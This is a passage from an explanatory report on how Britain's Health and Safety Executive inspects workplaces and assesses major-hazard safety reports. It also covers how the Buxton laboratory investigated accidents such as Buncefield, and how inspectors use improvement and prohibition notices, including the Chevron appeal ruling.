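The visit may end with only spoken advice. If the inspector finds a material breach, meaning one serious enough to put in writing, the bakery receives a letter called a notification of contravention. The letter explains which laws the bakery has broken, how it broke them and what it must do to comply, according to the training company ProTrainings' *Actions a health and safety inspector may take*. HSE also charges for the inspector's time. For worse breaches, the inspector can serve a notice or recommend prosecution. The inspector closes the case once documents,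 photographs or a second visit show that the bakery has fixed the problem.

In November 2025 HSE inspected 43 sites in Hull in two days. It found 19 duty holders breaking the law and served 23 improvement notices and two prohibition notices. Trainees carried out 65% of the visits, so HSE relies on them for a good deal of ordinary inspection, though the Hull campaign was partly a training exercise. In HSE's 2024/25 survey, 77% of duty holders said they had taken action because of a visit. They were describing their own conduct to their regulator, so the true share may be lower.

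### What an inspector can demand

Most employers cooperate, but none can lawfully refuse an inspector entry. Section 20 of the 1974 Act allows an inspector to enter a workplace without a court's permission at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector may bring a police officer if serious obstruction seems likely. The inspector may also bring equipment and anyone HSE has authorised, so a generalist can take a laboratory scientist onto the site.

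Once inside, the inspector can take photographs, measurements and samples, and can order that part of the site be left undisturbed. If an article or substance appears to have caused danger, or seems likely to cause it, the inspector can have it dismantled or tested, or take it away. The inspector can also require, inspect and copy documents, except legally privileged ones. Section 28 restricts HSE's disclosure of information obtained in this way, including trade secrets.

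An inspector can also require anyone who may have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The person may bring a companion. Refusing to answer is an offence. Prosecutors may not use the answers against the person who gave them or that person's spouse or civil partner, but can use them against others, including the employer.

Because of this protection, inspectors must choose between compelling someone to answer and being able to use the answers against them. A maintenance engineer who must answer may explain within a day why a valve failed, but the explanation cannot help to convict that engineer. An inspector who suspects the engineer of an offence should instead interview them under caution, when they may stay silent. Compulsion therefore works better for finding out what happened, or for building a case against a company, than for prosecuting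 the person questioned.

The powers depend on the courts to enforce them. HSQE (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, describes a roofer in Cornwall who ignored a request for information under section 20 and went on working without scaffolding after a prohibition notice. The roofer then failed to attend court, and the court issued an arrest warrant.

### Assessing a safety report

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) apply to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. The threshold for liquefied petroleum gas is 50 tonnes. From 200 tonnes, the operator must also submit a safety report, the onshore chemical industry's version of the safety case.

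HSE first has to find out which sites come under COMAH, the regulations on major accident hazards. In 2025 an HSE compliance officer was in Montrose, in Scotland, looking for sites where an accident might set off another at a nearby GlaxoSmithKline works. The search led inspectors to a fertiliser store that the company Glasson Grain ran from four locations. The company agreed that the four were one establishment, which held enough ammonium nitrate to come under COMAH. About 200 tonnes of the ammonium nitrate had caked into lumps, which can make it easier to detonate, and HSE served a notice prohibiting work unless the company dealt with the problem by a deadline. The compliance officer needed only to notice something odd and pass it to colleagues who were experts in explosives.

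Besides the usual contents of a safety case, the report must include the information the local authority needs for its own emergency plan and enough detail to inform decisions about building near the site.

HSE assesses the report jointly with the environment agency for that part of Great Britain. At a large gas store, an inspector from the chemicals division coordinates the work and usually reads the report's account of management. Risk assessment specialists check whether the operator has missed any possible accidents and whether its estimates of risk to individuals and the wider population are believable. A process safety specialist looks at how a tank could overfill and what would stop it. A mechanical engineer checks corrosion and pipe testing, and a control engineer checks the alarms and automatic valves. If the operator relies on a worker to close a valve within two minutes, a human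 factors specialist asks whether anyone could do so in the dark with an alarm sounding. The environment agency considers what would happen if the spill or the firefighting water reached a river.

HSE does not need all of these people for every report. Assessors concentrate on the accidents that could do the most harm and may check only a sample of the operator's claims. They can ask for missing calculations, the source of a failure rate, maintenance records or the operator's reasons for rejecting a further precaution.

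Assessors and operators settle most disagreements by discussion. The operator may produce better evidence or agree to make an improvement by a set date. Assessors can leave smaller doubts for a later inspection. If the operator still refuses to make an improvement, an inspector can serve an improvement notice, which the operator may challenge before an employment tribunal. In the worst cases, the regulators must ban operation.

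Firms in specialist industries have complained that they have too few ways to challenge a decision between discussing it with HSE and going to court. In an independent review for the UK government (2023), Gill Weeks heard from several of these industries that expectations could differ substantially between inspectors, sometimes at great cost to the firm. A group representing school science said that inspectors were treating schools like universities and hospitals, which hold far more radioactive and hazardous material. Some organisations feared that HSE would retaliate if they objected, although Weeks found no evidence that it did. Weeks thought HSE did its job very well in most industries, but recommended a clearer way to ask it to reconsider a decision.

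Some of this inconsistency comes from goal-setting law itself, because two competent engineers can disagree about whether another shut-off valve is reasonably practicable. An internal review by a third engineer would be quicker and cheaper than a tribunal, but it would take more of the specialists' time.

HSE finished 158 of the 186 assessments due in 2025/26 on time, or 85%, compared with a target of 75% and 81% the year before. The total combines COMAH safety reports with offshore and gas safety cases, so it does not show the rate for chemical sites alone. In the last three months of the year, HSE finished 26 of 33 on time, or 79%. The target is undemanding, since HSE could have finished 46 of the 186 late and still met it. It also measures only punctuality, so an assessment that misses a serious hazard can still count towards it.

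### Where the experts come from

HSE recruits most of its specialists from the industries they will regulate. In its advertisement for offshore process engineers, it requires experience in an operational role in offshore production, at the level of the person responsible for a company's process engineering standards. For process safety roles, it wants practical experience of chemical or oil processing. Such recruits know how plants run when things go wrong as well as how the manual describes them. They may also share the industry's assumptions, know the managers they are inspecting or hope to return to a job in the industry. Assessment by a team from several disciplines gives some protection against these biases, because colleagues from other backgrounds can question what a former insider takes for granted.

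There is clearer evidence that HSE struggles to hire and keep specialists than that they favour their old employers. Prospect, a union then campaigning for higher pay, concluded in 2023 that HSE's pay no longer competed with many comparable jobs, but HSE's own job advertisements also support that conclusion. In 2026 it offered offshore process engineers at least £73,335, about £20,800 more than the starting salary for onshore process safety specialists in the same grade. A marine engineer could also receive an offshore supplement of up to £10,000. HSE seems to pay close to the market rate where it has no choice, which leaves onshore specialists more likely to find better pay elsewhere. In *Why I'm striking* (2023), Taylor, an inspector, describes engineering and occupational health specialists leaving for better pay.

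Generalists are easier to recruit but slow to train, and experienced inspectors have to train them. Prospect calculated that HSE's field divisions had nine qualified inspectors for every trainee in 2013 and 1.7 in 2022. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, told MPs that the balance of experienced to less experienced inspectors is "not where we'd want it to be", according to the British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure*.

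Shortages do the most harm in the smallest disciplines. Research by the union Prospect, reported in Liability Risk and Insurance's *Union research reveals cuts at the Health and Safety Executive*, found that HSE at one point had only three occupational physicians and 18 occupational health inspectors, compared with 60 of each in the early 1990s. In a group of three, one retirement removes a third of the capacity, and a replacement may need two years of training. Prospect's members also reported that many COMAH sites lacked the inspection plans they should have had, because HSE was short of both generalists and specialists, but the union did not say how many sites.

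A single large accident can also occupy a whole team. The investigation of the 2012 gas leak at the Elgin field in the North Sea heavily stretched HSE's offshore division, according to Energy Voice. In 2013 HSE merged that division with its mines, gas and pipelines inspectors to form the Energy Division, and said the larger group would have spare capacity for another incident of that size. The division now has about 140 engineers and scientists. Pooling helps when inspectors' skills overlap, and HSE's construction engineers have supported its wind energy team on several projects. But a mines inspector cannot readily cover for an offshore process engineer who is busy with an investigation, so the safety cases that engineer would have read have to wait.

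## The Buxton laboratory: research, accident investigation and testing inside a regulator

HSE's specialists can check an operator's calculations, but some questions, such as how fire climbs a wooden escalator or how far vapour spreads from an overflowing petrol tank, need an experiment. HSE runs such experiments at its Buxton laboratory, which is older than HSE and first studied explosions in coal mines.

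### From coal mines to general industry

The British government began its own research into mine safety in 1911 at an experimental station in Eskmeals, Cumberland. It acquired the Buxton site in 1924 to work on a larger scale, according to Baillie, and opened it in 1927. One reason for the choice, according to HSE's *Our History Timeline*, was that the site could not be near a working coal mine, because test explosions would have alarmed local residents. People in Buxton were used to blasting from the quarries. Sister laboratories opened in Sheffield in 1928, and in 1947 the two sites became the Safety in Mines Research Establishment.

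Some of the establishment's inventions became ordinary equipment. Miners used to detect methane by watching the flame of a safety lamp change colour and shape. In 1962 Alan Baker, who worked at the establishment, patented the pellistor, an electronic sensor that made portable gas detectors possible. The establishment also expanded its fire research after a major fire at Creswell Colliery in 1950, and this work later proved useful outside mining.

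HSE took over the establishment in 1975, along with the government's laboratories for occupational medicine and hygiene. The mining scientists could apply much of what they knew about fire, dust and gas to factories and chemical plants.

### Why it became an agency, and when that ended

On 1 April 1995 HSE turned its laboratories into the Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL), an agency within HSE with its own chief executive, board and accounts. The change followed a review by John Rimington, HSE's director general. Ministers wanted the laboratory to behave more like a business. HSE's inspectors and policy staff became customers who had to specify and pay for the research they wanted, and the laboratory could also look for other customers.

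Less than two years after the change, Sir Paul Beresford, an environment minister, told MPs that exposure to the market was making the laboratory more efficient and effective, but he gave no figures (Hansard, 1997). The laboratory had spent an estimated £507,000 preparing for agency status. It also went through a "prior options" review, led by HSE's chief scientist (Hansard, 1995). Governments of the time used these reviews to consider whether to close, sell or contract out a public service, but the laboratory stayed in HSE.

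The agency was never very independent of HSE. Its chief executive reported to HSE's chief executive, who also chaired the board that agreed its plans. Temple's *Triennial Review Report* (2014) describes it as "quasi-commercial", expected to break even over time and to do a growing share of its work for customers other than HSE. But HSE remained a large buyer of research. It expected to spend about £28 million on commissioned research and technical support in 2013/14, according to Manufacturing Management's *HSE showcases this year's scientific research achievements*, though some of that went to outside contractors.

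Martin Temple, who then chaired the manufacturers' trade body EEF, recommended keeping the agency for now while officials studied which commercial model would suit it best. Ministers wanted to go further. In *The Government Response to the Triennial Review of the Health and Safety* (2014), they said they would make HSE as a whole more commercial, and hoped it would eventually cover a much larger share of its costs that way. They left the laboratory's status to a steering group considering the future of the whole organisation.

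The laboratory had its own board and accounting officer only until 2015, according to the UK Government's *Public Bodies review of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE)* (2023), led by Gill Weeks. HSE's *The Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2015/16* (2016) also refers to "the full integration of laboratory activities within HSE". The agency therefore ended in 2015, although The National Archives' catalogue entry *Health and Safety Laboratory Website* still describes it as an agency. HSE's timeline has HSL becoming the HSE Science and Research Centre in 2018, but that is the date of the new name.

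The most likely reason for the reversal is the plan to commercialise HSE as a whole. A separate trading arm made less sense once ministers wanted to sell the knowledge of inspectors and policy staff as well as that of scientists. Integration also let HSE put scientists on a project without drawing up a contract between HSE and its laboratory. Integration took a long time because the laboratory had built its own computer networks and data storage. Seven years after the merger, Weeks found that Buxton still had difficulty communicating electronically with the rest of HSE. HSE was then moving more than 120 specialist software tools onto its own systems, and expected to finish in March 2025.

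### What is on the site

The site covers 550 acres of hills and old workings. The army tested trench mortars there in the First World War, and staff still find shell fragments. HSE's *About Us* describes the site as the main home of the Science Division, which has 380 scientists, engineers, health specialists and support staff. They include explosives engineers, toxicologists, microbiologists, psychologists and mathematicians. The laboratory had about 400 staff when it was an agency.

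The land allows tests that would be dangerous or illegal almost anywhere else. A 1,200-foot concrete tunnel, built in 1964 for explosion tests, rests on sand so that it can shift under the pressure. Rail Engineer's *Health and Safety Laboratory* describes a 265-metre impact track whose rails run down both sides of a valley, so that heavy objects can collide on the flat ground at the bottom. Objects can also be dropped from a tower at heights of up to 25 metres. From the full height, they land at about 50 miles an hour, ignoring air resistance.

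Staff from Buxton and Sheffield came together in a new building in 2005. Weeks considered the laboratory's work world-class and the site a national asset, but thought HSE underused the site, which had spare offices and laboratories.

### Buncefield: from an explosion to new rules

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot, near Hemel Hempstead in Hertfordshire. The gauge stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch that should have shut off the flow when the petrol got too high also failed. Petrol poured over the top for more than 20 minutes, and a white mist spread across the depot and the neighbouring car parks. At 6.01 a.m. the mist exploded. The blast wrecked nearby offices and injured 43 people, but nobody died, largely because it was a Sunday. More than 20 tanks burned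 for days.

HSE and the Environment Agency investigated under a board chaired by Lord Newton, a former cabinet minister. The switch failure was the simpler part of the investigation. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who ran the depot did not understand what the padlock was for and had not fitted one, so the switch could not operate.

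The explosion was much harder to explain. Safety reports for petrol depots had mostly assumed that spilled petrol would lie in a pool and burn, because it would evaporate too slowly on a cold night to form a large cloud. Even if a cloud formed, engineers expected it to burn fairly gently in the open. A flame speeds up when it passes through pipework or other obstacles that stir up the gas, and car parks have few of these. A standard method predicted a blast pressure of 20 to 50 millibars. The damage in the car parks suggested 700 to 1,000 millibars, at least 14 times as much.

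Scientists at Buxton worked on the first puzzle, the size of the cloud. They reproduced the overflow by letting liquid fall from a height past a mock-up of part of the tank. Some of the petrol had struck a steel ring that stiffened the tank and broken up into droplets, which dragged in air as they fell. The lightest parts of the petrol evaporated from the droplets within seconds. This chilled the air and condensed its moisture, which explained the white mist on the security cameras. Simon Gant and Graham Atkinson, two of the laboratory's scientists, then used a computer model to simulate how the vapour moved over the ground around the depot. The simulated cloud spread in much the same way as the mist in the camera footage.

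Industry and government jointly funded research into the second puzzle, why the blast was so violent, and the Steel Construction Institute managed the project. Investigators had noticed trees and thick undergrowth along the lanes around the depot. In large tests at Spadeadam, a remote site in Cumbria run by another organisation, flames in a gas cloud sped up as they passed through rows of trees. Under some conditions the burning turned into a detonation, in which a shock wave travels through the gas faster than sound and ignites it. The researchers concluded that a detonation had probably occurred at Buncefield.

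Some of the Buxton scientists disagreed. Atkinson and colleagues argued that the pattern of damage fitted a series of very fast bursts of burning better than a single detonation. Both sides agreed that an overflowing tank could produce an enormous cloud that could explode violently in the open, and regulators needed to know little more than that to act.

A group of regulators, companies and unions published new standards for fuel depots in 2009. Petrol tanks more than 5 metres high that are filled at more than 100 cubic metres an hour need a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, separate from the ordinary gauge, and operators must test it regularly. HSE also changed its advice to councils on building near large petrol stores. It added a zone within 150 metres of the tanks where it advises against almost all development in which people would regularly be present.

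The investigation also led to a prosecution, and in 2010 a court ordered five companies to pay a total of about £9.5 million in fines and costs. To show who was responsible, investigators had to establish exactly how the gauge and the switch failed. The new standards relied more on the cloud experiments, which a police laboratory would have had little reason to run because the prosecution did not depend on them.

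### King's Cross and Glasgow

On 18 November 1987 a fire started under a wooden escalator at King's Cross underground station in London. After about 15 minutes it erupted into the ticket hall, killing 31 people. Witnesses had described a small fire, and investigators could not explain how it had grown so suddenly. Scientists at Harwell, the government's atomic research centre, ran a computer simulation of the fire. It suggested that the flames had lain down along the escalator instead of rising towards the ceiling, which experts found hard to believe.

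HSE's scientists built a one-third-scale escalator at Buxton and set it alight. The flames lay flat in the trench between the escalator's sides, heated the wood above them and then shot out at the top, as the simulation had predicted. This "trench effect" was previously unknown. The simulation and the experiment matched witnesses' accounts, although a scale model does not reproduce every feature of a full-sized fire. London Underground later replaced its wooden escalators, and in 1989 new regulations tightened fire precautions in underground stations.

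The third case involved HSE's own earlier conduct. In May 2004 an explosion destroyed the ICL Plastics factory in Glasgow, killing nine people and injuring more than 30. Investigators, including the laboratory's scientists, traced it to a buried steel pipe that carried liquefied petroleum gas, as vapour, from a tank in the yard. The pipe had corroded, and gas had leaked through the ground into the basement. Two companies in the ICL group were fined a total of £400,000.

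A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Gill reported in 2009. Gill criticised HSE for not making sure that anyone dug up the buried pipe after it had raised the pipe's condition with the firm in the late 1980s. HSE and the gas industry then ran a programme to find buried metal gas pipes and replace them, usually with plastic. The laboratory could explain how the pipe had failed, but it was not well placed to judge whether HSE, its own parent body, should have prevented the explosion, so that question needed an outside judge.

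### What HSE uses the laboratory for

Accident investigations produce evidence for the courts. When inspectors use their powers to seize a broken valve or a length of pipe, the laboratory can cut it open, test the metal and work out how it failed. Its scientists helped investigate the corroded pipe on the Brent Charlie platform, and Shell was fined £560,000 in the resulting case (HSE). Defence lawyers can question the scientists' methods and call their own experts. In English criminal courts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side that pays.

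Inspectors need scientific help with everyday risks as well as disasters. The Sheffield laboratory started analysing dust for mines inspectors in 1944, when more miners were developing lung disease. In 1998 scientists developed a device that samples workers' breath to show whether they have absorbed certain chemicals. More recently HSE has studied why firms that cut engineered stone worktops control dust so poorly. The dust can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In January 2025 HSE published guidance for worktop installers on training and safe working.

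The laboratory also does research for policy, and the main current example is its work on hydrogen. The government has been considering replacing natural gas with hydrogen for heating, and companies want to use it in lorries, ships and aircraft. Before changing the law, ministers need to know whether people can store and use hydrogen safely. In 2024/25 HSE assessed the safety evidence for H100 Fife, a trial of hydrogen heating in Scottish homes. Its research also supported changes to the law to cover offshore hydrogen production and carbon capture (HSE).

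Liquid hydrogen shows why this work needs a large site. It boils at about −253°C, so its tanks have a vacuum between two walls to keep out heat. If the vacuum fails, the liquid boils rapidly, and the tank may burst unless its relief valves release the gas fast enough. For Zero Emissions Sustainable Transport (ZEST), a three-year project led by the aircraft maker Airbus, Buxton's scientists designed and built equipment to test what happens when the vacuum fails. HSE contributed research worth £2.75 million to the project. Another project is examining the risks of refuelling hydrogen vehicles on forecourts that also sell petrol and diesel.

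Weeks argued that HSE should study such technologies while companies are still developing them. Otherwise its inspectors would struggle to keep up, and companies might build equipment that HSE later judged unsafe and made them redesign. But a regulator that has helped to develop a technology may find it harder to say that the technology is too dangerous.

Fourth, the laboratory sells tests, training, consultancy and research to companies and public bodies. The rail regulator, for example, commissioned it to review the regulator's model for assessing how well railway companies manage safety. The laboratory's scientists compared the model with the characteristics of organisations that handle high risks but have few accidents.

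The laboratory also has some influence through the committees its staff sit on. In January 1997 the laboratory's staff sat on 73 British, 62 European and 25 international committees representing British interests, and led the British team on 33 of the European and international ones. Experimental results can enter technical standards through committees like these, and inspectors can then treat the standards as good practice.

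### The money and the buildings

HSE earned £13.6 million from contracts with customers in 2024/25, including £5.7 million for scientific research. The total was equivalent to a little over 4% of HSE's spending that year, which falls far short of ministers' hopes in 2014.

The buildings are expensive. HSE acquired its Buxton laboratory and Bootle headquarters through the private finance initiative (PFI), under which a private company finances a public building and the public body pays an annual charge for it. The 30-year contract ends in 2035. In 2021/22 the charge for the two sites was £11.7 million, about half of what HSE spent on all its property.

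The charge also makes it harder to fill the empty space. The Treasury requires the laboratory to recover the full economic cost of outside work, including a share of the PFI charge. This raises its prices and limits its access to some public research grants. Weeks suggested leaving the full PFI cost out of some bids, because HSE has to pay for the building whether or not anyone uses it.

Suppose a project would cost £80,000 in staff and materials, plus £40,000 for its share of the buildings. A customer offering £100,000 would leave HSE £20,000 better off than if the laboratory stood idle, but the rule requires HSE to refuse. The argument for a lower price holds only if the laboratory has spare capacity. If the project takes scientists away from an investigation, its true cost is higher than £80,000. Private test laboratories could also fairly object to a public competitor that did not have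 to charge for its buildings.

Government spending controls caused smaller problems. More than 100 of the laboratory's instruments need regular servicing and calibration, at about £1,000 each, or their results are invalid. When Weeks reported, HSE had to request approval separately for each instrument every year, and the Cabinet Office had refused to let it combine the requests. From April to November 2022, HSE's chief executive approved 85 spending requests of various kinds and sent 59 of them on to the Cabinet Office, which approved them all. The Cabinet Office has since issued new guidance that seemed likely to ease some of these problems.

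### Selling to the firms HSE regulates

A regulator that sells its services to the firms it regulates has a conflict of interest. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a professional body, raised this concern in 2014 when ministers announced their commercial plans (JAD Consulting, 2014). Temple, who had recommended more commercial work, agreed that HSE should be careful not to become too commercial (SHP's *HSE triennial review Q&A with Martin Temple*).

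A scientist might give a paying customer the result it wants, but even honest work can cause problems. If a company pays Buxton to test a new valve and the valve later fails, HSE may have to investigate equipment that its own scientists approved. The company's lawyers could use the earlier report in its defence. Paid work could also delay investigations by occupying the same few experts.

For example, HSE advises councils on whether to allow new building near chemical sites. In 2014 it proposed to sell advice, through the laboratory, to developers and chemical companies before they applied for planning permission. This can stop a bad scheme early, but HSE would then have to give the council impartial advice on a scheme it had been paid to help with.

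The laboratory's review of the rail regulator's assessment model raises a milder version of the problem. The review was favourable, and the laboratory later became the regulator's partner in training people to use the model. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this work influenced the review, but an independent reviewer would ideally have no chance of earning money from what it reviews.

HSE has several safeguards. It sells its services under a separate name, Solutions from HSE, partly so that employers can tell paid products from its free guidance (HSE). Its lawyers, who do not work for the laboratory, decide whether to prosecute. In its 2015/16 report, HSE said it actively managed conflicts arising from commercial work, and described a register of board members' interests and a rule that they declare conflicts at meetings. Those measures would cover a board member who owns shares in a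 chemical company, but they don't address the laboratory's own contracts with such companies.

HSE has separate oversight of its scientific quality. It set up a Science and Engineering Assurance Committee in April 2016, and a Science Quality Assurance Group now reports to its board. In January 2026 Cath Noakes, an engineering professor at the University of Leeds, presented the group's review of HSE's scientific work on artificial intelligence. The group found committed, expert scientists and good processes, and recommended some improvements. Reviews like this can catch weak methods, but they are less likely to reveal whether customers' money has influenced which questions the scientists study. The group also answers to the same board that oversees HSE's income.

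The small scale of the sales probably protects HSE more than any of these committees does, since it could lose any one customer without much damage to its budget. A small team that depends on one company for most of its projects would be more exposed, and HSE's overall figures would not show it. Weeks found no sign that the laboratory was seeking industry's money. Its scientists were comfortable working for HSE, less comfortable working for other departments, and least comfortable working for industry.

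## Notices, appeals and prosecution: what an inspector can order

HSE can establish that a machine is dangerous, but its owner has to make it safe, and some owners delay or refuse. The 1974 Act lets an inspector respond with two kinds of written order, the improvement notice and the prohibition notice. An inspector can sign either without a court's approval, although some inspectors must follow internal procedures first, according to HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*. In 2024/25 HSE issued about 18 notices for every prosecution it completed.

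### Two notices and a power to seize

Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector may serve an improvement notice on anyone the inspector believes is breaking health and safety law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. The notice names the provision breached, gives the inspector's reasons and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. The deadline must be at least 21 days after service, which is the time allowed for an appeal. Under section 23, the inspector may attach a list of measures, which may refer to an approved code of practice and offer a choice of ways to comply.

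An inspector can issue a prohibition notice under section 22 if they believe that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, or will involve one if it goes ahead. No breach of the law is needed, and the notice can stop work that has not yet started. It can take effect at once or at the end of a set period, as with the notice about Glasson Grain's caked fertiliser. The firm may restart the activity without an inspector's agreement once it has dealt with the matters in the notice. It commits an offence if it restarts before dealing with them.

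Section 25 allows an inspector to seize an article or substance that they reasonably believe is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury, and to make it harmless, if necessary by destroying it. The inspector must then write a report explaining why.

| | Improvement notice | Prohibition notice | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the Act | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| What the inspector must believe | Someone is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again | An activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury | An article or substance is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury |
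| When it takes effect | By a deadline at least 21 days away | Immediately or on a set date | Immediately |
| What an appeal does | Suspends the notice | Leaves the notice in force unless the tribunal suspends it | Section 24 provides no appeal |

A firm can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal within 21 days. These tribunals mostly hear disputes between workers and employers, but they can appoint assessors to help them. The tribunal may confirm, change or cancel the notice.

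An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice until the case ends. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the firm asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees. This protects workers from serious danger during the appeal, though the firm may lose money on a stoppage that turns out to have been unnecessary. The Act applies this stricter rule only where someone could be badly hurt. For lesser breaches, a firm can delay complying by appealing against an improvement notice, even if it expects to lose.

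A notice can also damage a firm's reputation. HSE publishes notices on a public register, which customers may check before awarding a contract. It waits five weeks after serving a notice before publishing it, to allow for appeals and its own checks (HSE). Inspectors cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, as the UK Supreme Court noted in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), so an appeal is the only way to remove one. In that case the inspector's side told the court that firms very commonly appeal in order to stay off the register.

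### From a risk to an action

Two inspectors who see the same fault might choose different sanctions. HSE tries to limit this with its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, a step-by-step guide that local councils also use for the workplaces they inspect. The inspector works out the actual risk, compares it with the risk that would remain if the firm obeyed the law, and uses the difference, called the risk gap, to choose an action.

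One of HSE's examples concerns a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal so that a tool can cut it. A long metal bar sticks out of the lathe and rotates with no guard around it. If the bar catches a worker's sleeve, it can drag the worker in.

The inspector first considers a prohibition notice to stop work on the lathe, because serious injury is a real prospect. The notice would remove the immediate risk, but the firm may have other unguarded machines, or may take the guard off again next month. The inspector therefore goes through the rest of the model to decide whether the firm needs a further order or deserves punishment.

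The actual risk depends on how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. The inspector rates the lathe as a "probable" risk of serious personal injury. Regulations from 1998 require effective measures to keep people away from a rotating bar, and a proper guard would cut the likelihood to nil. The model has a table for comparing the actual risk with the risk that would remain with the guard fitted, and a separate table for accidents that could hurt many people. The gap for the lathe is "extreme", the largest of four sizes.

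The inspector then asks how authoritative the standard is. A defined standard appears in an Act, regulations or an approved code. An established standard comes from published or well-known guidance, including industry guidance. An interpretative standard is one that HSE's specialists have not generally published, or that an inspector has worked out from first principles. The gap and the authority of the standard together give a starting point.

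| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Spoken warning | Spoken warning | Spoken warning |

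The rule about rotating bars is in regulations, so the expected action under the model is an improvement notice and possible prosecution. The inspector then considers the firm itself. If an inspector wrote to it about the same lathe two years ago and it did nothing because a guard would have slowed production, both the earlier warning and the motive strengthen the case for prosecution. A firm with a clean record, where nobody had been hurt, might receive only the notices. These factors usually move the outcome by no more than one step. Finally, the inspector checks that the action serves the public interest and is likely to keep the firm within the law.

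Under the model, an inspector first rates what could have happened, so that luck does not affect the rating. An actual injury counts only later, when the inspector considers the firm's record and the harm done. But the ratings are words, and HSE admits that judging likelihood can be subjective. An inspector who knows lathes well may call a risk "probable" where a trainee calls it "possible". HSE reviews a sample of decisions to catch such differences, and tells inspectors that the model must not replace their own judgement.

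The table also makes enforcement weaker where nobody has written a standard. A firm with a substantial gap gets a notice if it ignored published guidance, but only a letter if the inspector had to work out what the firm should have done. This is fair to the firm, which had no guidance to look up, but it gives workers using new technology less protection than workers using established machines such as lathes. The prohibition notice partly makes up for this, because an inspector can serve one without showing that the firm broke a particular standard.

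The model has a separate table for sites that need permission to operate. If an operator breaks the conditions of its permission and the gap is substantial or extreme, the model points to revoking or refusing the permission, or directing the operator to act. An operator that submits no safety case normally receives an improvement notice. HSE does not usually prosecute for missing paperwork that creates no risk by itself, unless the firm's record or wider policy gives it a reason to.

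### Chevron and the corroded stairs

In April 2013 an inspector named Conner and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They looked at the stairs and metal gratings leading to the helicopter deck, the main way on and off. The metal was corroded, and one of the team hit a panel with a fire axe to test its strength. Conner concluded that somebody could fall through and served a prohibition notice.

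Chevron appealed. In July it took the metalwork ashore for testing, and the expert's report followed in March 2014. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had hit with the axe, which might also have passed if it had not been hit. The tribunal said it would have kept the notice, with changes, if it had considered only what Conner knew or should have known. But it took the test results into account, found there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice.

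The courts disagreed about whether a tribunal hearing an appeal could consider evidence that emerged after the inspector acted. In a 2015 English case, the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal should ask only whether the facts available at the time justified the inspector's action. Lord Justice Laws argued that an inspector may have a duty to act on a reasonable fear, and that an appeal should not make that action look improper because of later discoveries. Scotland's highest civil court took the other view in Chevron's case. Lord Carloway said that the purpose of many appeals is to show that the original decision rested on wrong facts, and that the English rule would prevent this.

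The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Scottish judges in February 2018. Lady Black reasoned that section 22 depends on the inspector's opinion, but that the appeal is against the notice. The tribunal must therefore decide whether the risk existed on the day of service, using any relevant evidence, including evidence that emerged later. Under the English rule, a firm that had proved its stairs were sound might still have had to replace them before it could use them. HSE's side suggested that inspectors would not enforce such a notice. Lady Black found this inadequate because the firm would still face a possible prosecution and a damaging entry on the register.

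Lady Black expected the ruling to make inspectors bolder rather than more timid. Losing an appeal on new evidence is no criticism of the inspector, and an inspector who knows that a tribunal can correct a mistake may feel freer to act. The notice also stays in force in the meantime, so a firm that ignores it commits an offence even if the tribunal later cancels the notice.

After *Chevron*, inspectors can act on what they know and firms can have errors put right, which is a sensible approach to uncertainty. Suppose an inspector stops ten activities, each with a one in five chance of being seriously dangerous. About eight of the stoppages will prove unnecessary, yet the inspector may have been right to order all ten. Judging inspectors by results would discourage most of those notices, but ignoring results altogether would leave eight firms with orders that had no basis in fact.

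The correction can be slow and expensive, however. Chevron's expert report came 11 months after the inspection. The company could afford to remove its stairs and have them tested, but a small builder facing the same notice probably could not. HSE had warned the court that wider appeals would bring delay and cost. The court answered that tribunals could control their timetables and that firms under a prohibition notice would want to move quickly. Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, wrote that notices had previously been hard to overturn even where a company could show that its practices were safe. The ruling made overturning them easier, mainly for firms with the money to gather evidence. It could also help HSE, since the tribunal may consider later tests that show the danger was real.

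### Stopping harm that takes years

Inspectors can use prohibition notices against dust that may take years to injure someone, as well as against immediate dangers such as a rusty stair that someone could fall through, because the Act counts disease as personal injury. In 2026 they ordered four companies to stop working with engineered stone because the firms were not controlling the dust that causes silicosis (HSE).

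In July 2026 HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider. The company carried out health checks on workers exposed to wood dust and noise. HSE found that the company used untrained, unqualified and unsupervised people, who could miss the early signs of asthma, dermatitis and hearing loss. The notice stopped the activity. HSE later served an improvement notice because nobody competent was overseeing the checks and the company had no clear procedure for reporting bad results.

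The provider sold employers a check on whether dust or noise was harming their workers, and the inspectors objected that a poor check gave false assurance. HSE thus treated a failure in the checking as a danger in its own right, even though the provider had not created the dust or the noise. The link to injury is less direct than with a lathe, because a poor check would lead to harm only if the employer's controls also failed and a better check would have caught the problem in time. An appeal on such facts would test how broadly "a risk of serious personal injury" can be interpreted.

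### The decision to prosecute

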